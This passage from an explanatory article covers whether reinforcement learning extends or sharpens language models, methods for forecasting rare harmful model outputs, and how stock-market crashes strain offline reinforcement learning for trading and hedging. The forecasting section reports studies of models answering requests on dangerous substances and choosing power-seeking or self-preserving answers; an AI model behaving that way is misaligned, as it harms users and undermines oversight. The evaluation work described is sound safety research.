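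This pattern can occur with only two problems. Suppose a base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. This is a large improvement for a user who wants one answer, but the lost ability to solve the second problem may matter more to a developer who plans to train the model further.

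In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), Fang Wu and colleagues likewise found that models usually lost access to more correct answers through training than they gained. Two replies from the same year disagreed. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported gains on some tasks that the base model failed in every attempt. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected to the measure because a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach a correct number through faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers with sound reasoning, the trained models outperformed the base models at large k as well.

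The second objection corresponds to Chen and colleagues' distinction between covering an answer and covering a complete response. A model can cover the answer well and the reasoning badly, but not the reverse. Pass@k measures only the answer, so random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question succeeds at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time.

A claim that training takes a model "beyond" its base model is also meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. A model that samples from all its tokens gives every response some positive probability, so strictly speaking, training cannot add any response. In practice, the claim is that the base model would need too many attempts to succeed. By the 3/n rule, its success rate may still be as high as 0.3% after 1,024 failures, and a long training run can find and reinforce successes at that rate.

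Training on easier problems can also teach a model to solve a hard problem that it almost never solved before. Suppose the hard problem requires two skills, and the base model applies each one correctly once in 1,000 attempts. If the two are independent, it solves the problem once in a million attempts. Training on easier problems that need only one of the skills could raise each success rate to one half, and the model would then solve the hard problem in a quarter of its attempts. The base model's coverage limits the first step of this training, but its pass@k on the hard problem would poorly predict the success rate after training.

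Without such intermediate problems, rewarding only complete success provides little guidance, as in Ren and Xie's combination-lock problem. Reinforcement learning can therefore extend a model's abilities when the training tasks include intermediate steps, but otherwise it mostly sharpens existing ones. The 2025 experiments are consistent with this interpretation, since the clearest gains came from longer training on more varied tasks, but the experiments do not isolate the cause.

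### Forecasting rare harmful outputs

Low-probability responses may include solutions that developers want to find or harmful outputs they want to prevent. A model may answer a few thousand test queries safely and then receive billions from users. At that scale, the 3/n limit on the failure rate from a test without failures is far too loose. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by measuring the probability that the model responds harmfully, even if the sampled response was harmless.

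Small probabilities add up. If the average probability is one in 100,000, then 100,000 queries lead to at least one harmful response with a probability of 63%. Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, so the method forecasts how high these will be in a larger set:

1. It calculates the probability p of the harmful response for each test query and turns it into a score, −ln(−ln p).
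2. It takes the ten queries with the highest scores and fits a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. It extends the line to the much smaller shares that matter in a large deployment.

On such a line, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has p = 1 in 1,000,000 and the worst of 1,000 has p = 1 in 100,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a sixth, from 13.8 to 11.5. Two more tenfold increases, to 100,000 queries, would bring it to 8.0, so the forecast for the worst query is p = about 1 in 3,000.

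Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single calculation instead of thousands of samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all settings, 72% of predictions were that close.

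The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Together with the 72%, this implies that the remaining forecasts were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases and the simpler one in 72%, which matters because underestimates are the dangerous kind of error.

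A model can give the same instructions in many wordings, so one specific sentence is a narrow target. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete responses and checked them for key information. The method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different developer instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

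Extreme value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distributions. The method assumes that the scores belong to one of these, the Gumbel family, whose tail is a straight line on this scale, and that the ten highest test scores already lie in the tail. Jones and colleagues support the first assumption with the accuracy of the forecasts and an analogy to the way prediction loss falls with more training, but they do not prove it.

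The assumption fails if the worst queries are different in kind from the test queries. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such query, in which case its ten highest scores carry no information about the trick. But there is an 86% chance that at least one of 100,000 user queries uses it. More test queries would eventually reveal the trick if they came from the same distribution as the users' queries. Jones and colleagues assume that they do, and their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Attackers who see a model refuse will change their queries, so the fitted line will no longer describe the distribution of users' queries.

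## Market crashes as a test of the conditions

The trading-day example used an invented crash probability of 0.0004 per day, but stock indices have long enough histories to check it. These histories also show how well crashes fit the theorems' assumptions that the logged records are independent draws and that the market stays the same after the log ends.

### How often prices fall sharply

US exchanges halt trading when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls too far in a day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and their advisers, counts 16 days since 1962 on which the index traded at least 7% below the previous close. *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (Baker, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) uses a lower threshold and includes rises. The table adds two counts based on closing prices.

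| Event | Period | Days | Share of all days | Expected number in 2,500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US market moves at least 2.5%, up or down | 1900–2023 | 1,179 | 3.5% | 88 |
| S&P 500 trades at least 7% down | 1962–early 2021 | 16 | 0.11% | 2.7 |
| S&P 500 closes at least 7.5% down | 1950–2026 | 9 | 0.05% | 1.2 |
| S&P 500 closes at least 10% down | 1950–2026 | 2 | 0.01% | 0.3 |

A closing fall of 7.5% is about as rare as a crash in the trading-day example. However, the nine days with such a fall occurred in only three years (two in 1987, four in 2008 and three in 2020). If these falls were independent, a ten-year log would have a 31% chance of containing none. Of the 68 periods of ten calendar years since 1950, 41, or 60%, contain none. Before 1987, the index had gone 50 years without such a fall.

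Smaller moves also cluster. Baker and colleagues found that daily moves of at least 2.5% averaged 2.9 a year from 2012 to 2019, then occurred 18 times in 22 trading days in February and March 2020. A learner trained on data from 2012 to 2019 would have seen about 23 such days, fewer than the 36 in 2020 alone.

Counting crises is therefore more realistic than counting days. With three crises in 77 years, the 95% confidence interval for the average rate runs from one every 124 years to one every nine years.

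### Three crashes

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. The exchanges had no market-wide rule for halting trading until the following year.

On 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and recovered within minutes. Some shares traded for one cent. A log of daily closing prices would hardly show this event. The S&P 500's worst closing loss that year was 3.9%, and it came two weeks later. So whether a log covers a crash can depend on how often it records prices.

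In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, 7% falls in the S&P 500 halted US trading on four days within a week and a half. On 16 March, trading halted one second after the market opened, before most shares in the index had completed their opening auction, and the index closed down 12%. It had risen 9.3% on the previous trading day.

### Small traders, large traders and crowds

On 28 February 2020, investors traded 19.4 billion shares in the US. An order for 10,000 shares would have been about one two-millionth of that volume and would have barely moved prices. For a trader of this size, the market is close to exogenous and density ratios stay small.

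When prices are exogenous, a researcher can also replay a recorded crash with any position, including ones nobody held. Like the recombined records described earlier, these replays add no new crashes to the data.

Trading costs also change in a crisis, even for small traders. *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi, 2026) reports that, for a set of S&P 500 options, half the gap between buying and selling prices averaged 0.56% of the option's price in 2019 and 1.94% in 2020. The paper's agent had trained with a constant cost of 1%.

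Large traders move prices. On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund used an automated algorithm to sell $4.1 billion of S&P 500 futures in 20 minutes, which caused a liquidity crisis in that market, according to Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020). A replay of prices from an ordinary day would have let the fund sell everything at the recorded prices.

Many small traders can have the same effect if they follow similar rules. In 1987, many institutions used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling index futures as prices fall. The presidential task force that investigated the crash concluded that this mechanical selling made it worse.

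Suppose 40 funds each trade 0.5% of the daily volume and adopt the same learned policy, which sells on 2% of days. On those days, their sales make up 20% of the volume. If selling on that scale occurred on only one logged day in 2,500, the density ratio for this state would be 0.02 × 2,500 = 50. A fund that looks only at its own orders would miss this high ratio because it would treat the market as exogenous. As in the earlier games, the log would have to show how the market behaves when others also change their strategies.

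### Crashes under changing rules

All the guarantees assume fixed transition probabilities, but exchanges have repeatedly changed what happens during a crash:

| Introduced | Falls that halt trading | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow, then 12% and 19% | One hour; two hours |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points on the Dow, then 5.4% and 8.5% | 30 minutes; one hour |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% on the Dow | From 30 minutes to the rest of the day |
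| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% on the S&P 500 | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; the rest of the day |

A log from 1987 describes a market in which a trader could keep selling after a 7% fall. By March 2021, the 2012 rules had halted trading four times, each time at the 7% threshold and all within eight trading days.

Some critics worry that prices fall faster as they near a circuit-breaker threshold, because traders rush to sell before trading halts. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found no evidence of this at the 7% or 13% thresholds, but drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold because it lacked data. A learner with the same records would have no better basis for predicting what happens near a 20% fall.

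The causes of large moves have also changed. Baker and colleagues had readers classify newspaper reports from the day after each move. Wars and commodity prices were prominent causes in the early twentieth century, as was regulation in the 1930s. For 17% of US moves since 1900, the newspapers gave no identifiable reason.

Governments and central banks also affect what happens after a crash. After a 20% fall in share prices, a large rise attributed to monetary policy or government spending becomes about five times as likely. A trading policy that buys after crashes may have learned to do so from past rescues, and its value depends on whether the authorities step in again.

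### Trading and hedging through a crisis

Much of the recent work on reinforcement learning in crises concerns options. A dealer who sells a call option loses money if the index rises. The standard protection is delta hedging, or holding enough of the index to offset small price moves. An option's delta is the change in its price when the index rises by one point, so a dealer who has sold a call with a delta of 0.5 buys half a unit of the index.

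Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, trained an agent to choose how much of the delta to hedge. It learned from S&P 500 data for 1996 to 2017, and they tested it on January 2018 to August 2023. Each episode lasted 40 trading days, and the aim was a good CVaR at τ = 0.05. The agent's average result over the worst 5% of episodes was −77.7, compared with −80.2 for delta hedging, so the loss was 3.1% smaller. The benefit depended on the market:

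| Market during the episode | CVaR of delta hedging | CVaR of the learned policy | Change in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile and falling | −201.9 | −184.0 | 8.9% smaller |
| Calm and falling | −67.6 | −64.6 | 4.4% smaller |
| Calm and rising | −50.9 | −54.7 | 7.4% larger |
| Volatile and rising | −122.5 | −134.6 | 9.9% larger |

The agent had learned to hold a position that gains when the index falls, which works like insurance. Simple rules tuned on the training data achieved at most about half of the agent's overall improvement.

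The test has 1,386 possible starting dates, but it provides weaker evidence than 1,386 independent episodes would, because the episodes overlap and a single crash day can appear in 40 of them. The worst 5% corresponds to about 69 starting dates, most of which could come from two short crises. Resampling by starting date gives the 2.5-point improvement a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 3.8 points. Resampling whole blocks of 63 trading days accounts for the overlap better and gives an interval of −2.1 to 8.1 points, so the improvement could be zero.

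Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, tested a separate agent for each year from 2015 to 2023. Each agent trained on data that ended two years before its test year, and Zernikov used the year in between to select the final version. The agents hedged purchased call options and were penalized for every daily loss. The benchmark was the delta from Black–Scholes, the standard option-pricing model.

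In 2020, the agent roughly halved the downside variance of final results, a measure of how widely the bad outcomes vary. Neither its average over the worst 5% of episodes nor its score on daily losses was significantly better than the benchmark's.

The clearest failure came in 2022, when the agent did significantly worse than the formula on daily losses. Its training data by then included the sudden crash of March 2020, but this had not prepared it for a long decline. The agent had learned to hedge slightly less than the formula recommends. This usually works because expected volatility tends to rise when the index falls, which supports the price of the call. In 2022 the index fell 19.9%, but rising volatility offset only 7.9% of the effect of the falling index on call prices. On days when the index and the call both fell, the agent's hedge recovered 92% of the loss on the call, while the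 formula's hedge recovered 101%.

Studies of share trading often report larger gains, but these are harder to attribute to learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading* (2025), a combination of three learning algorithms traded from January 2016 to 8 May 2020. Its largest loss from a peak was 9.7%, compared with 37.1% for the Dow. In March 2020, however, the agents followed a rule that the designers had written, which was to sell everything and wait when an index of market turbulence passed a threshold. The test also ended too soon to show how much the rule might cost in a long recovery.

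A model chosen on data from a good period may also do badly in a crash. *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) compared several agents that traded Bitcoin. The agent with the best Sharpe ratio on the validation data, 2.11, had a ratio of −0.55 in the test period, when Bitcoin lost 34%. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of returns. The agent still did better than holding Bitcoin, which had a ratio of −0.87.

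Testing in several countries adds less evidence than it seems to, because markets often fall together. Baker and colleagues found that newspapers in 18 countries outside the US attributed 38% of large moves in their own markets to US news. *CAST* (2026), which describes a trading system designed to limit losses, reports consistent results in four markets during the crises of 2020 and 2022. Since the markets in each crisis were probably not independent, these eight results are closer to two independent tests than to eight.

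A researcher in 2026 who strictly separates training and test data still knows what happened in March 2020, and this knowledge can influence the choice of reward, trading costs and test period. Only a test on a future crisis would avoid this.

### Simulated crashes and what they assume

Simulators can produce as many crashes as a researcher wants, but each relies on assumptions about what crashes are like. Chen, Cheng and colleagues trained the same agent on four kinds of data and tested every version on the real market of 2018 to 2023:

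| Training data | Main assumption | Worst-5% loss compared with delta hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Historical index and option prices | Future crises resemble those of 1996–2017 | 3.3% smaller |
| Historical index prices, option values from a formula | Option values reflect a constant volatility | 1.9% smaller |
| Simulated prices with changing volatility | A formula describes how volatility moves with prices | 1.1% smaller |
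| Simulated prices with constant volatility | Daily returns follow a bell curve | 1.0% larger |

Each figure is the average of three training runs. Historical data did best, although the gap between the first two rows could be due to chance, given the overlap between episodes.

The last row shows how a huge dataset can lack crashes. The simulator's annual volatility of 19% is about 1.2% per day, so a one-day fall of 7.5% is 6.5 standard deviations below the average. Training used 60,000 episodes of 40 days, or 2.4 million simulated days. The chance that these contain even one such fall is about one in 11,000.

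Historical replay includes crashes, but it repeats the same few. Between 1996 and 2017, the S&P 500 closed down at least 7.5% on four days, all within a nine-week period in 2008. If starting dates are random, about 1.5% of the 40-day episodes, or 900 of the 60,000 used in training, include at least one of these days. All of these episodes come from the same crisis. Oversampling them would raise their number, but it relies on the assumption that the next crisis will resemble 2008.

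Colombi and colleagues argue for simulation because real data are scarce and reflect only one history. They fitted a model with randomly changing volatility to option prices from each trading day of 2018, a year in which the worst daily fall was 4.1%. They trained their agent only on simulated episodes, 360,000 in total, and then tested it on real prices from 2019 to 2022. The agent could trade the index and a second option, which also protects against changes in volatility.

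The agent reduced the standard deviation of profits and losses by 59% relative to delta hedging, compared with 52% for a standard method that uses the same two instruments. Most of its advantage over that method came in volatile periods. This is encouraging for simulation, but the 1,193 test episodes come from only 15 separate 60-day windows, four of them in 2020. The agent also held more of the second option than the standard method did, in line with the simulated model, so it would probably inherit the model's mistakes.

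A stress test measures how a policy performs in a scenario that the designer specifies, without needing an estimate of how likely that scenario is. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026), for example, puts trading agents based on language models through an artificial crash. Agents with an added memory had peak-to-trough losses 15% to 19% smaller than agents without one, at all three levels of severity tested. Varying the severity shows whether the result depends on the size of the fall, but not how the agents would cope with a different kind of crash, such as one in which they cannot find buyers.

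Robust learning replaces the single scenario with a set of possible markets. In *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied it to a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell. Caution improved results in liquid markets, but too much caution reduced profits in illiquid ones because the firm's offers attracted too few trades. The model included only one market maker, so the results do not show what would happen if all market makers became cautious at once.

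### The peso problem

A log without crashes can also make a risky policy look profitable. Economists call this the peso problem. From 1954 to 1976, Mexico kept the peso fixed at 12.5 to the US dollar. In the early 1970s, peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits, so anyone who studied only those years would have concluded that holding pesos was an easy way to profit. In 1976 Mexico gave up the fixed rate, and the peso soon lost more than a third of its value. The higher interest had compensated depositors for a risk that did not appear in the earlier data.

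Suppose a trader can sell insurance that brings in 0.5 per day and costs 1,000 in a crash. If the daily crash probability is 0.0004, the true average profit is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 per day. But 37% of ten-year logs contain no crash, and in those the profit is 0.5 every day. If the probability is 0.0008, the trader loses 0.3 per day on average, yet 14% of ten-year logs still contain no crash.

Density ratios do not reveal the crash risk here. The seller does not know in advance which days will bring a crash, so a crash is a possible outcome of an ordinary day, not a separate state, and a log with many sales covers the policy well. A pessimistic learner that bases its penalty only on the recorded variation would subtract nothing. The central guarantee still holds because V_max includes the possible loss of 1,000, but with C = 2 and a log factor of 5, its error bound is about 63 per day, which is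 far too large to help the seller decide whether to sell.

Market prices can supply some of the missing information. If buyers paid exactly their expected loss, a price of 0.5 would imply a crash probability of 0.0005. But people usually pay extra to avoid a large loss. The same price could reflect a probability of 0.0004 and an extra payment of 0.1, or a probability of 0.0001 and an extra payment of 0.4, so the price alone does not determine the probability.

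Colombi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by fitting their simulator to option prices so that taking on risk earns no extra return on average. Their agent can improve its score only by reducing costs and variance, so it cannot learn that selling insurance is profitable on average. The simulated risks still come from 2018 option prices, and the model has no sudden jumps, so it may understate how abruptly prices can fall.
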